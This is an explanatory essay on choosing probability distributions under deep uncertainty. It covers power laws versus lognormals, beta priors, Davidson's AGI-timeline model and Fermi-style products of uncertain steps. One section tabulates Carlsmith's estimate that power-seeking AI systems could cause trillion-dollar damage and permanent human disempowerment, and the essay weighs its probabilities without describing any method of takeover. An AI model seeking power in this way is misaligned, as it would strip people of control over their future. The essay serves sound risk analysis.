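Records of past events are often enough to rule out a thin tail, but they are much less useful for choosing between kinds of heavy tail.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, tested 24 data sets that others had thought might follow power laws, from earthquakes to book sales. They fitted a power law to the values above some threshold and measured the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fit. They then generated many artificial samples from the fitted power law and rejected it if 10% or fewer of them had a larger gap. Finally, they compared how probable the data were under the power law and under rival families.

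The power law survived the first test in 17 of the 24 cases, but the lognormal also survived in 23. The exception was the size of web downloads, which the power law also fit badly. The authors considered the power law truly convincing for only one data set, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. But *Powerlaw* (2013), which introduces a software package for such tests, reports that a lognormal fits word frequencies equally well.

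Their war data cover 115 wars from 1816 to 1980, measured by battle deaths relative to population, and 70 of these lay above the threshold. The fitted power law has a tail exponent of about 0.7, so its mean is infinite. (The paper reports 1.7, the exponent of the density, which is larger by one.) The lognormal, whose mean is finite, fitted slightly better, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance, so the data are compatible with either a finite or an infinite mean.

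This is because, on a graph with logarithmic axes, the density of a power law is a straight line, while the density of a lognormal bends gradually downwards. The wider the lognormal, the more gradual the bend. In the 1-to-100 example, the lognormal's slope matches that of a power law with exponent 1.2 at 100 and 2.4 at 1,000. The difference is large, but only one accident in 2,000 exceeds 1,000 under this lognormal, so an analyst would need many thousands of accidents to see the bend clearly.

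With samples of 100 or fewer, the test that Clauset and colleagues used typically couldn't reject a power law even when the data came from an exponential distribution. *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026) reports a similar problem when only the largest values of a lognormal sample are tested. The 100 largest values passed as a power law 90% of the time. With the 500 largest, the test rejected the power law in half the samples.

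More data can't completely remove the difficulty. *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but not Power-Law Distributed* (2026) notes that the lognormal contains the power law as a limiting case. Above a given threshold, the lognormal approaches a power law as $\sigma$ grows and the median shrinks. A large sample can therefore show that a pure power law is wrong, as the title claims for Bitcoin, but a sufficiently wide lognormal can always approximate a power law. The comparison also depends on the software. An earlier version of the paper's fitting method couldn't reach the limiting case, and correcting this changed the results.

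Clauset and colleagues warn that two curves can look identical over the range of the data and still give enormously different predictions for larger events. A forecaster of unprecedented accidents is always predicting events larger than any in the data, so her choice of curve depends mainly on the process that produces the accidents and on any limits to the quantity.

### Whether fat tails should be the default

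Taleb, a former options trader, argues that fat tails deserve much more attention than they get in standard statistics, because rare events determine the mean and a sample usually contains too few of them. For the power law behind the "80/20 rule", in which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the wealth, he calculates that about 92% of observations fall below the true mean. Most samples will therefore make such a quantity look smaller or safer than it is.

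He also objects to treating the worst event on record as the worst possible one. Engineers might build a levee to withstand the highest flood on record, but that flood was itself higher than any before it. Under a power law, disasters have no typical size. If a normally distributed quantity is more than four standard deviations above the mean, it is probably only slightly more than four above. If a quantity follows a Pareto distribution with $\alpha = 1.5$, the average of all values above any threshold is three times the threshold.

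He also argues from doubt about the model. A normal gives a probability of about one in a billion to a value at least six standard deviations above the mean, so anyone who sees such a value should conclude that the normal was wrong, unless they were almost certain of the normal beforehand. These are strong arguments against using a normal out of habit, but weaker arguments for a power law, since a wide lognormal also allows huge surprises and leaves most observations below the mean.

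The main argument against using fat-tailed distributions by default is that real quantities have limits. Even Taleb and Cirillo (2015) accept this in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*. A war can't kill more people than are alive, a company can't sell more than the economy produces, and the available energy limits the harm from an earthquake. Any quantity with an upper limit has a finite mean, however fat its tail looks in the data. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the same reasoning to pandemics and describes their infinite mean as only apparent.

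Growth can also slow well before an absolute limit, as fuel, money or susceptible people run out. One way to model this is to multiply a power law's density by $e^{-\lambda x}$. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), which tests this curve on cyber losses, explains that the curve never rules out a huge value but makes values beyond a certain size practically impossible to observe. Clauset and colleagues clearly preferred such a cutoff to a pure power law for almost a dozen of their data sets, including forest fires and earthquakes, which is good evidence against extending a power law indefinitely.

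But a distant limit provides less reassurance than it seems to. Take the Pareto from the example and count any damage above a cap as equal to the cap:

| Cap on damage | Mean damage |
| --- | --- |
| $1 billion | $30 million |
| $1 trillion | $382 million |
| $100 trillion (roughly a year of world output) | $2 billion |

The mean is now finite, but it depends mostly on the cap, which the forecaster may know only to within a factor of a thousand. Chen and Wang also object that capping an infinite-mean model can give unstable or misleading results. They prefer to keep infinite-mean models where those fit the data better, and to avoid methods that need a finite mean. That advice is harder to follow when a decision depends on expected value, especially the expected value of the long-run future.

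The mean also depends on how she imposes the cap. With a cap of $1 trillion, moving all the probability above the cap onto the cap gives a mean of $382 million. Discarding that probability and rescaling the rest gives $244 million. Taleb and Cirillo prefer to compress the tail smoothly so that it approaches the cap without reaching it, which gives about $340 million here. Their method avoids an abrupt cutoff, but it would be a poor choice for deaths in a global catastrophe because it assigns zero probability to everyone dying, the outcome that people who worry about extinction most want to include. Moving the probability above the cap onto the cap gives extinction a positive probability, but the forecaster should then check that she believes that probability is right.

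The forecaster can also have a fat tail without the Pareto's very low median. Mitzenmacher describes research on incomes in which a lognormal fits most of the population and a power law fits the rich, and he recommends curves that combine the two. The forecaster can likewise keep the lognormal up to 100 and attach a Pareto tail above that. Her median stays at 10, and she only has to choose $\alpha$ for the last 5% of the probability.

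She can choose $\alpha$ by asking what her mean estimate of the damage would be if she learned that it had exceeded 100. With a Pareto tail, this mean is $100\,\alpha/(\alpha-1)$. If she says about 200, then $\alpha$ is 2 and her overall mean is 26, almost the same as for the plain lognormal. If she says 1,100, then $\alpha$ is 1.1 and her overall mean rises to 71.

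## Probabilities: the beta distribution and its rivals

A person's probability for an event already expresses her uncertainty, unlike the damage from an accident, which people can measure afterwards. Putting a distribution over that probability still makes sense when the distribution is about some further fact that she doesn't know. For instance, a new type of machine might have a long-run failure rate $p$, and her distribution over $p$ describes which rates she finds plausible. (This $p$ is the $\theta$ of de Finetti's theorem.) The unknown fact could also be which of several arguments about a risk is correct, as in the earlier P(doom) example.

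As in that example, a single bet depends only on the mean. If her density for $p$ is $f$, her probability that the next machine fails is

$$\int_0^1 p\, f(p)\,dp = E[p].$$

Someone who says "5%, though it could be anything from 0 to 40%" should accept the same bets on the event as someone who says "5%, and I'm sure". But the two people should act differently if there will be many machines, or if they can learn more before deciding.

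### Imagined successes and failures

The usual family for an uncertain probability is the beta distribution, which has two positive parameters:

$$f(p) = \frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}, \qquad 0 < p < 1,$$

where $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Its mean and variance are

$$m = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \text{Var}(p) = \frac{m(1-m)}{\alpha+\beta+1}.$$

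We can read $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as the numbers of successes and failures in imagined past observations. A "success" means that the event happened, even if the event is a disaster. If the event then happens $k$ times in $n$ real trials, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. The result is another beta with parameters $\alpha+k$ and $\beta+n-k$, so the forecaster updates by adding the real counts to the imagined ones.

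Beta(0.5, 9.5) and Beta(5, 95) both have a mean of 5%, but the first is equivalent to ten imagined trials and the second to a hundred. After ten real trials without the event, the first mean falls to 0.5/20 = 2.5% and the second only to 5/110 = 4.5%. If the event instead happens on the first trial, the means rise to 14% and 6%. A forecaster who can't say how wide her distribution should be can ask how far ten trials without the event would lower her estimate, and choose parameters to match.

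The width of the distribution for $p$ also changes the risk from repeated exposure. The probability of getting through $n$ trials without the event is $E[(1-p)^n]$, which depends on the whole distribution.

| Belief about $p$ | Chance of at least one event in 1 trial | In 10 trials | In 100 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Beta(5, 95) | 5% | 39% | 97% |
| Beta(0.5, 9.5) | 5% | 31% | 71% |

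The wide distribution includes a good chance that $p$ is tiny, in which case even a hundred trials would probably be safe. So if a single event would be fatal, greater uncertainty about $p$ makes long-run survival more likely for the same mean. The expected number of events is $5\%\times n$ in every row, so someone who can recover from each accident and cares only about the total damage can ignore the width here too.

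Further research is worth more when the distribution is wide. Suppose a precaution for one trial costs \$3 million and would prevent an accident costing \$100 million. With either beta, the expected loss without the precaution is \$5 million, so she should take the precaution. If she could first learn $p$ exactly from a study, she could skip the precaution whenever $p$ was below 3%. Under Beta(0.5, 9.5), the chance of that is 55%, and the study would save her \$1.1 million on average. Under Beta(5, 95), the chance is 18% and the average saving is only about \$130,000.

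### A mean of 5% with a median of 0.5%

A normal distribution fits a small probability as badly as it fits accident damage. With a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, zero is half a standard deviation below the mean, so about 31% of the distribution falls below zero. Cutting off the negative values and rescaling the rest doesn't solve the problem, because the mean then rises to 10%.

To find the beta with the same mean and standard deviation, we rearrange the variance formula:

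$$\alpha+\beta = \frac{0.05\times 0.95}{0.10^2} - 1 = 3.75,$$

so $\alpha = 0.05 \times 3.75 \approx 0.19$ and $\beta \approx 3.56$. This curve stays within the limits, but it is extremely skewed. Its median is about 0.5%, a tenth of the mean, and it puts a 10% chance on $p$ being below one in a million. A forecaster who only meant "about 5%, give or take ten points" may not believe that at all, so she should look at a few quantiles before she accepts the curve.

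If someone's view of AI risk has this shape, they can truthfully say both that the risk is probably below 1% and that their P(doom) is 5%. If asked for a "best guess", they might give the median, 0.5%, while another person with the same beliefs gives the mean, 5%. The two would seem to disagree by a factor of ten. The mean is the right answer for any decision that depends on whether the catastrophe happens. The spread might come from one disputed argument, several uncertain steps multiplied together, or differences between forecasters. Whatever its source, anyone who has already averaged over it shouldn't add a margin "for uncertainty" to the 5%.

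If each new generation of AI systems counts as a trial, ten safe generations would lower an estimated 5% risk of catastrophe per generation to 2.5% under Beta(0.5, 9.5) and to 4.5% under Beta(5, 95). Both calculations are wrong if later systems are more dangerous than earlier ones, because the beta update assumes that every trial carries the same risk. A safe record with weak systems is then little evidence that strong ones are safe, and evidence about the arguments about risk may matter more than the number of safe generations.

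### Other curves for a probability

A *logit-normal* distribution assumes that the log-odds of a probability are normally distributed. It suits people who think in odds and in factors of two or ten, and its quantiles are easy to set. For example, a median of 2% and a 95% quantile of 20% give log-odds with a mean of −3.89 and a standard deviation of 1.52. The mean of the distribution (4.9% in this example) has no simple formula, and updating the distribution requires numerical computation.

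A *log-uniform* distribution gives equal probability to equal ratios, so a risk between 0.1% and 1% is as likely as one between 1% and 10%. It appeals to people who say they don't know the order of magnitude. But it needs a lower limit above zero, and its mean and median depend on that limit. From 0.1% to 100%, the mean is 14% and the median is 3.2%. If the lower limit is one in a million, the mean falls to 7% and the median to 0.1%.

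The third alternative is a mixture of a low-risk world and a high-risk world. Someone might give a 90% chance to a world where $p$ is 1% and a 10% chance to one where $p$ is 41%, which again makes the mean 5%.

| Distribution | Median | Chance that $p$ is below 0.1% | Mean after ten trials without the event | Mean if the event happens on the first trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta(5, 95) | 4.7% | almost 0 | 4.5% | 6% |
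| Beta(0.5, 9.5) | 2.4% | 11% | 2.5% | 14% |
| Logit-normal | 2.0% | 2% | 2.3% | 18% |
| Log-uniform, 0.1% to 28% | 1.7% | 0 | 2.2% | 14% |
| Mixture of 1% and 41% | 1.0% | 0 | 1.0% | 34% |

All five distributions start with a mean of about 5%. The wide beta, the logit-normal and the log-uniform give similar answers after ten uneventful trials, so the choice between them matters little for that purpose. The mixture's mean drops much further, because ten safe trials would be very unlikely in the high-risk world and so almost rule it out.

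The curves differ more near 0 and 1. For a beta, the chance that $p$ lies below some small value $x$ is roughly proportional to $x^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, dividing $x$ by 100 divides that chance by only 10, so Beta(0.5, 9.5) still puts a 1% chance on risks below one in 100,000. The logit-normal in the table puts less than one chance in a million on them, because its density falls to zero at both ends faster than any power of the distance. A beta behaves the same way near 1 as near 0 if $\beta$ is as small as $\alpha$.

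The log-uniform distribution is asymmetric. Over the range from 0.1% to 100%, it puts a third of its probability between 0.1% and 1% but only 1.5% above 90%. Anyone who takes near-certain doom seriously would object to using it as a starting point. If an event will probably happen, it is better to use the log-uniform for the chance that it doesn't.

A mixture of two exact values rules out every other value, including 0.1% and 99%. The forecaster can avoid this by giving each world its own beta, and she also has to update the weights on the worlds. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* illustrates this updating with a red button. God has flipped a coin. If it landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if tails, 1%. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. After one silent press, the probability of heads falls from 50% to 17%, and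 the chance of a pop on the next press is 14%.

Davidson also shows that someone who keeps the weights fixed contradicts himself. Suppose that under one theory each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, under the other the button never works, and Alex gives each theory a 50% chance of being true. He must then think there is at least a 50% chance that the first three presses are silent. But if he never changes his weights, he gives each press a 25% chance of making a sound, so he gives three silent presses a chance of only $0.75^3 \approx 42\%$.

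### Laplace's rule applied to AGI

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, is a detailed example of using a beta prior under deep uncertainty. It estimates the probability that somebody develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He asks what a person should have believed in 2021 if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and had heard only how much effort the field was making and that it hadn't yet succeeded.

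He begins with Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from a uniform distribution for $p$, or Beta(1, 1). If each calendar year is a trial, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the probability of AGI in 2021 was 1/66. The chance of a further 16 failures is

$$\frac{65}{66}\times\frac{66}{67}\times\cdots\times\frac{80}{81} = \frac{65}{81} \approx 0.80,$$

which leaves a 20% probability of AGI by 2036.

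Davidson rejects that seemingly moderate 20% because the same prior would have implied, in 1956, a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Nobody who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have believed this. Under a uniform prior, the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year is that it hasn't come so far. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. It is 83% if each trial lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month.

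The same problem affects a flat prior for P(doom). A person who claims to know nothing and spreads their belief evenly between 0 and 1 has a P(doom) of 50%, which is a strong opinion. The log-uniform prior's 14% or 7% is no more neutral, since it depends on the choice of limits. Davidson came to distrust priors justified by simplicity, symmetry or maximum entropy, and recommends using records of similar cases wherever possible.

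### A better starting point

Davidson keeps the beta but describes it with two numbers that are easier to judge. The *first-trial probability*, $1/N$, is the chance of success in the first year. The number of *virtual successes*, $v$, is just $\alpha$, and it controls how fast the estimate moves. After $n$ failures, the probability of success on the next trial is

$$\frac{1}{N + n/v}.$$

If the first-trial probability is 1/100, then 50 years of failure lower the annual chance to 1/600 when $v = 0.1$, to 1/150 when $v = 1$ and to 1/105 when $v = 10$. Davidson finds the update for $v = 0.1$ much too large, since 50 failures aren't surprising at 1% a year. He thinks an update as small as the one for $v = 10$ would make sense only if people had known very precisely how hard AGI was. He prefers values of $v$ between 0.5 and 1. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022),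 a visual guide to the report, likewise treats a larger number of virtual successes as greater confidence about how difficult AGI is.

The first-trial probability has much more influence on the result, and the evidence for it is weak. Davidson looked at several groups of comparable cases. In his 11 examples of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, the median time to success was 75 years. All 11 succeeded, so he made some allowance for fields that failed. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year, which is the best data he found but the least relevant. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure, and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

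| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in 2021, after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 1/114 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

The 64 years of failure cut Laplace's annual probability by a factor of 33 but barely affect the estimate in the last row. Davidson concludes that "people have tried for ages and failed" is a weak argument for a very low probability. On this model, anyone whose probability is far below 5% must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

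Besides counting trials by time, Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. Both were growing quickly, so many trials would take place before 2036, and his central estimates rose to 8% and 15% respectively. He then combined the three ways of counting in a mixture, with 30% on each and 10% on AGI being impossible, and updated the weights to account for the failed trials up to 2020. The result was 8%, with low and high estimates of 1% and 18%. According to Epoch AI's summary, the final distribution reaches 10% around 2044 and has a median after 2100.

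The weight on "impossible" is another check on the inputs. If it starts at 20% and the first-trial probability is 1/300, it rises only to 23% by 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, it rises to 67%, because failure is stronger evidence of impossibility when early success was expected. Davidson considers that jump implausible and takes it as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

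### Objections and later evidence

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the approach useless, arguing that AGI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one whose probability could help us estimate the probabilities of later trials. Research builds up in stages, and nobody could have produced AGI in 1957. Davidson replies that the model can do without trials. We can treat it as a distribution over the total number of years needed, and ask only whether that distribution is reasonable. He concedes that there is then no particular reason to choose this family of distributions.

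He also tested models in which several separate problems must all be solved, in any order or one after another. When he held the chance of success within the first 100 years fixed, the annual probabilities started much lower but came within a factor of two of the original model after about 50 years. This is fairly good evidence that the estimate isn't badly wrong just because research happens in stages. It gives less support to the first-trial probability, because all the versions share it.

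The 8% was a forecast from the end of 2020. Davidson calculated that if five more years passed without AGI, the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall to 4.6%, largely because fewer years would remain. AGI as he defines it had not arrived by the end of 2025, so 4.6% is now the figure to start from.

But the model leaves out what AI systems can do. Davidson listed this as a weakness and thought it made the near-term probabilities too high in 2021, because AI systems then were nowhere near AGI. More recent evidence about capabilities has moved some forecasters towards earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That is when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)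 moved its timelines slightly earlier again. These are the judgments of a few people, and an automated coder could arrive well before AGI, so they don't refute the 4.6%, which was only meant as a starting point.

Converting probabilities to odds shows how strong the later evidence must be. A probability of 4.6% is odds of about 1 to 21. To get from there to 50%, a person must think that everything they have learned about AI capabilities is about 21 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. If they started from Davidson's low estimate of 1%, the evidence would have to be about 99 times as probable.

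## Risks estimated as a product of uncertain steps

Davidson's model covers only the arrival of AGI, and a catastrophe would need other things to go wrong afterwards. People often estimate the overall risk by listing the steps that lead to catastrophe, giving each step a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying these probabilities. If the probabilities are uncertain, their product has a very skewed distribution.

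Multiplying the steps causes the skew. The product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal, whose mean is about 7 times its median when $\sigma = 2$. The lognormal is only an approximation here, because a product of probabilities can't exceed 1. The skew remains, though, because one very low step pulls the product close to zero, while a step at 100% leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and the probability of each step is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the three are independent, the product has four possible values:

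| Number of steps at 0.9 | Chance | Product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/8 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.729 |

The mean is 0.125 and the geometric mean is 0.027. The product has a 50% chance of being below 0.01, and the last row accounts for nearly three-quarters of the mean.

### Correlation between steps

Someone certain that each step had a probability of exactly 0.5 would also get 0.125. When steps are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, so the width of each distribution doesn't affect it.

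Correlation does make a difference. For two steps,

$$E[p_1 p_2] = E[p_1]\,E[p_2] + \text{Cov}(p_1, p_2).$$

In the three-step example, a single unknown fact, such as how hard advanced AI is to control, might put all three probabilities at 0.1 or all three at 0.9. The product is then 0.001 or 0.729, with a mean of 0.365, almost three times the mean for independent steps. With six such steps, the mean is 0.016 if they are independent and 0.27 if they are perfectly correlated, a factor of 17. Independence is therefore the assumption that matters most for the mean. Correlation doesn't change the geometric mean, which is 0.027 in both three-step cases, because the average of a sum of logarithms doesn't depend on how the terms are correlated.

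A forecaster can allow for correlation without a simulation by updating her probabilities after each step. In the correlated case, she gives the first step a probability of 0.5. If it happens, she should become 90% confident that she is in the high-risk world, which raises her probability for the second step to 0.82. If that happens too, her probability for the third step is 0.89. Multiplying 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89 gives the correct 0.365. If she used 0.5 for all three steps, she would be ignoring the evidence from the steps she assumes have already happened.

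### The Fermi paradox

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 why nobody had seen any sign of alien civilisations, given how many stars there are. The usual way to estimate $N$, the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy, is the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors: the rate at which stars form; the share of stars with planets; the number of habitable planets in each such system; the shares of those planets that go on to develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology; and the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts. Most people enter one best guess for each factor. If the resulting $N$ is large, the lack of any sign of them looks like a paradox.

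Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from treating guesses about uncertain factors as certain. In their toy model, the chance of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is exactly 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it contains none is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. When they drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The expected number of civilisations is still 100, but the average now includes some extremely crowded galaxies and many nearly empty ones.

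They then applied this to the real equation in two ways. First, they collected published estimates of each factor, picked one per factor at random, multiplied them and repeated this many times. Second, they used their own distributions, most of which were log-uniform, such as 100 to 10 billion years for how long a detectable civilisation lasts. For the rate at which life begins, they used a lognormal with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

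| | Published estimates, resampled | Their own distributions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of $N$ | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median of $N$ | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that we are alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

These probabilities don't account for the lack of alien signals. Accounting for it raises the 52% to between 53% and 99.6%, depending mostly on whether we think a civilisation would have spread across the galaxy by now.

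Almost everything in the second column depends on the origin of life. When Sandberg and colleagues set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy was still 41%. Their central guess was that life begins about once per habitable planet, but their distribution is so wide that nearly half the probability falls on rates too low for the other factors to offset. So the 52% mainly reflects a judgment that nobody knows the rate to within dozens of orders of magnitude, which is hard to dispute while nobody knows how life began. The resampled estimates are much narrower but still give a 30% chance that we are alone. The distribution of $N$ has two humps on a log scale, unlike a lognormal, because seven factors are too few to smooth out one that is so uncertain.

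Both methods treat the factors as independent. Sandberg and colleagues tested correlations caused by life spreading between planets and by gamma-ray bursts sterilising them, and found only modest effects.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) contains the best-known estimate of AI risk as a product of uncertain steps. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power over people would help those plans. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the estimate covers the period up to 2070.

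| Step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
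| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the steps. Small changes to the steps would have been enough to reach 10%, since 75%, 92%, 46%, 75%, 46% and 95% multiply to about that. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He says even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about.

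Carlsmith warned about three problems with his method. People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they treat the steps as less correlated than they are. The number of steps may affect the answer, because anyone reluctant to go above 90% will get at most 35% from a chain of ten steps, however likely each one is. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps doesn't, for example if someone builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith thought this last problem might add a percentage point or two.

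To check whether the number of steps affected his estimate, he rewrote the argument with only three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent and was used to thinking in six steps, so the agreement is weak evidence. Using fewer steps can also hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

### Which average the 1.6% is

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Froolow, who works in health economics, applied the Fermi method to Carlsmith's argument. Froolow entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation that put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if somebody builds AGI. The essay's headline estimate was about 1.6%.

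The data came from 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey assumed that somebody builds AGI and set no deadline. It otherwise followed Carlsmith's steps, but added one to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately cause with an AI system they control. Froolow changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, then ran 5,000 simulations. Each simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers.

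Just over half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and about one in twenty was above 50%. The 1.6% is the *geometric mean of odds* of the 5,000 simulated risks. To calculate it, we convert each probability $p$ to odds, $p/(1-p)$, take the geometric mean of the odds and convert that mean back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the simulated risks is 9.65%.

Froolow contrasted the 1.6% with 18.7%, the product of the average answers to the six questions, and attributed the difference to uncertainty that earlier estimates had ignored. But the 18.7% also comes from geometric means of odds, taken for each question before multiplying, and this kind of average is closer than the ordinary mean to answers near 0% or 100%. For answers of 50% and 99%, it is 91%, while the ordinary mean is 74.5%, and for 1% and 50%, it is 9% rather than 25.5%. Averaging before multiplying therefore gives a high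 figure, because many answers about single steps were close to 100%, and averaging after multiplying gives a low one, because many of the products were close to zero. In reply to a question, Froolow admitted that changing the calculation method partway through the table was slightly naughty, and said it was meant to show the discrepancy.

Commenters asked for several other averages of the same survey, and Froolow calculated them:

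| Treatment of the answers | Ordinary means | Geometric means of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average each question, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Mix answers from different people, multiply, then average | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |

With ordinary means, the simulation changes almost nothing, as expected from the rule for independent steps. Keeping each person's answers together has a much larger effect, raising the mean from 9.65% to 17.3%. The mean rises because people who thought one step was likely tended to think the others were likely too, and mixing their answers removed this correlation. Some of the gap may also come from questions that people left blank.

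One commenter illustrated the problem with two forecasters, Aida, who gives each of the six steps 10%, and Bjorn, who gives each 99%. Their overall risks are one in a million and 94%, so someone who thinks each is equally likely to be right should put the risk at 47%. Mixing their answers step by step lowers the mean to 2.6%, because most of the resulting combinations take some steps from Aida and others from Bjorn. The geometric mean of odds of the two original risks is only 0.4%. Froolow preferred this figure because an average of 47% practically ignores Aida, but also called correlation the strongest objection to the essay. Froolow replied that the correlations in the survey were fairly small and mostly involved the question about how hard it is to build safe systems. The rise from 9.65% to 17.3% suggests that they still matter.

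Mixing the answers could be justified if the correlation came only from some people's tendency to give high numbers to every question. It would be a mistake if respondents were reacting to a shared cause, such as how capable the systems turn out to be. The survey can't separate these explanations.

The 1.6% estimate also depends heavily on extreme answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, as a commenter suggested, raises it to about 7%.

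### Where the Fermi analogy fails

The calculations for the galaxy and for AI risk look alike, but they answer different kinds of question. If the expected number of civilisations is $N$, the chance that the galaxy has none is about $e^{-N}$. If we are uncertain about $N$, the chance of an empty galaxy is therefore

$$E[e^{-N}],$$

which can be far higher than $e^{-E[N]}$. Each star is like one trial with the same unknown probability. As with the hundred trials under a wide beta distribution, uncertainty about that probability makes it more likely that nothing happens in any of them.

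A catastrophe that can happen only once is a single trial, so its probability is $E[p]$. The blogger Scott Alexander explained the Fermi result by imagining that God flips a coin and creates either 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The average is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance of none, so the average is a bad guide to whether any exist. A commenter on Froolow's essay pointed out that if the coin instead decides between a 3% and a 33% risk of extinction, the overall risk is the average, 18%.

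The simulation's own results also rule out 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe. In 7.6% of the simulations, the risk was above 35%. If we take these as possible worlds with those chances, they alone contribute at least $0.076 \times 0.35 = 2.7\%$, even if the risk in every other world is zero. The mean of 9.65% is the figure to use for a bet, on the simulation's assumption that the steps are independent. (Whether a geometric mean is a good way to pool several people's forecasts is a separate dispute.)

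Froolow replied that the choice of average was a side issue and that the main point was the shape of the distribution, which implied that funders should put more effort into learning whether the risk from AI is high or low. As in the earlier example of the precaution and the study, learning more is valuable when the distribution is wide, whether the current probability is 9.65% or 17.3%.

Another commenter doubted that the simulations describe high-risk and low-risk worlds. One respondent might believe that survival depends on something like a coin flip in 2040. Another might think there is a 50% chance that AI is easy to control, in which case the chance of survival is 99%, and a 50% chance that it is very hard, in which case the chance is 1%. Both would put the chance of survival at 50%, but only the second thinks there is a fact about how hard control is that research could discover. Froolow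 asked for a single number at each step, so the spread in the simulation measures how much people disagree, which may be more or less than each person's own uncertainty. The survey didn't collect the evidence needed to support the statement that we probably live in a world with a risk below 3%.

### Chains and other structures

Several commenters objected to the chain itself. It assumes that every step must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, while some researchers believe that many things must go right to avoid one. In the three-step example, suppose that any one of the three failures is enough to cause a catastrophe. We survive only if none of them happens, so the risk is

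$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3).$$

With each $p$ still equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the mean risk is now 87.5% if the probabilities are independent and 63.5% if they are perfectly correlated. Correlation now lowers the risk, and the long tail is on the low-risk side. Someone who treats the steps as independent and gives equal weight to this structure and the original chain would estimate the overall risk at 50%. The weight on each structure then matters far more than the uncertainty about any single step.

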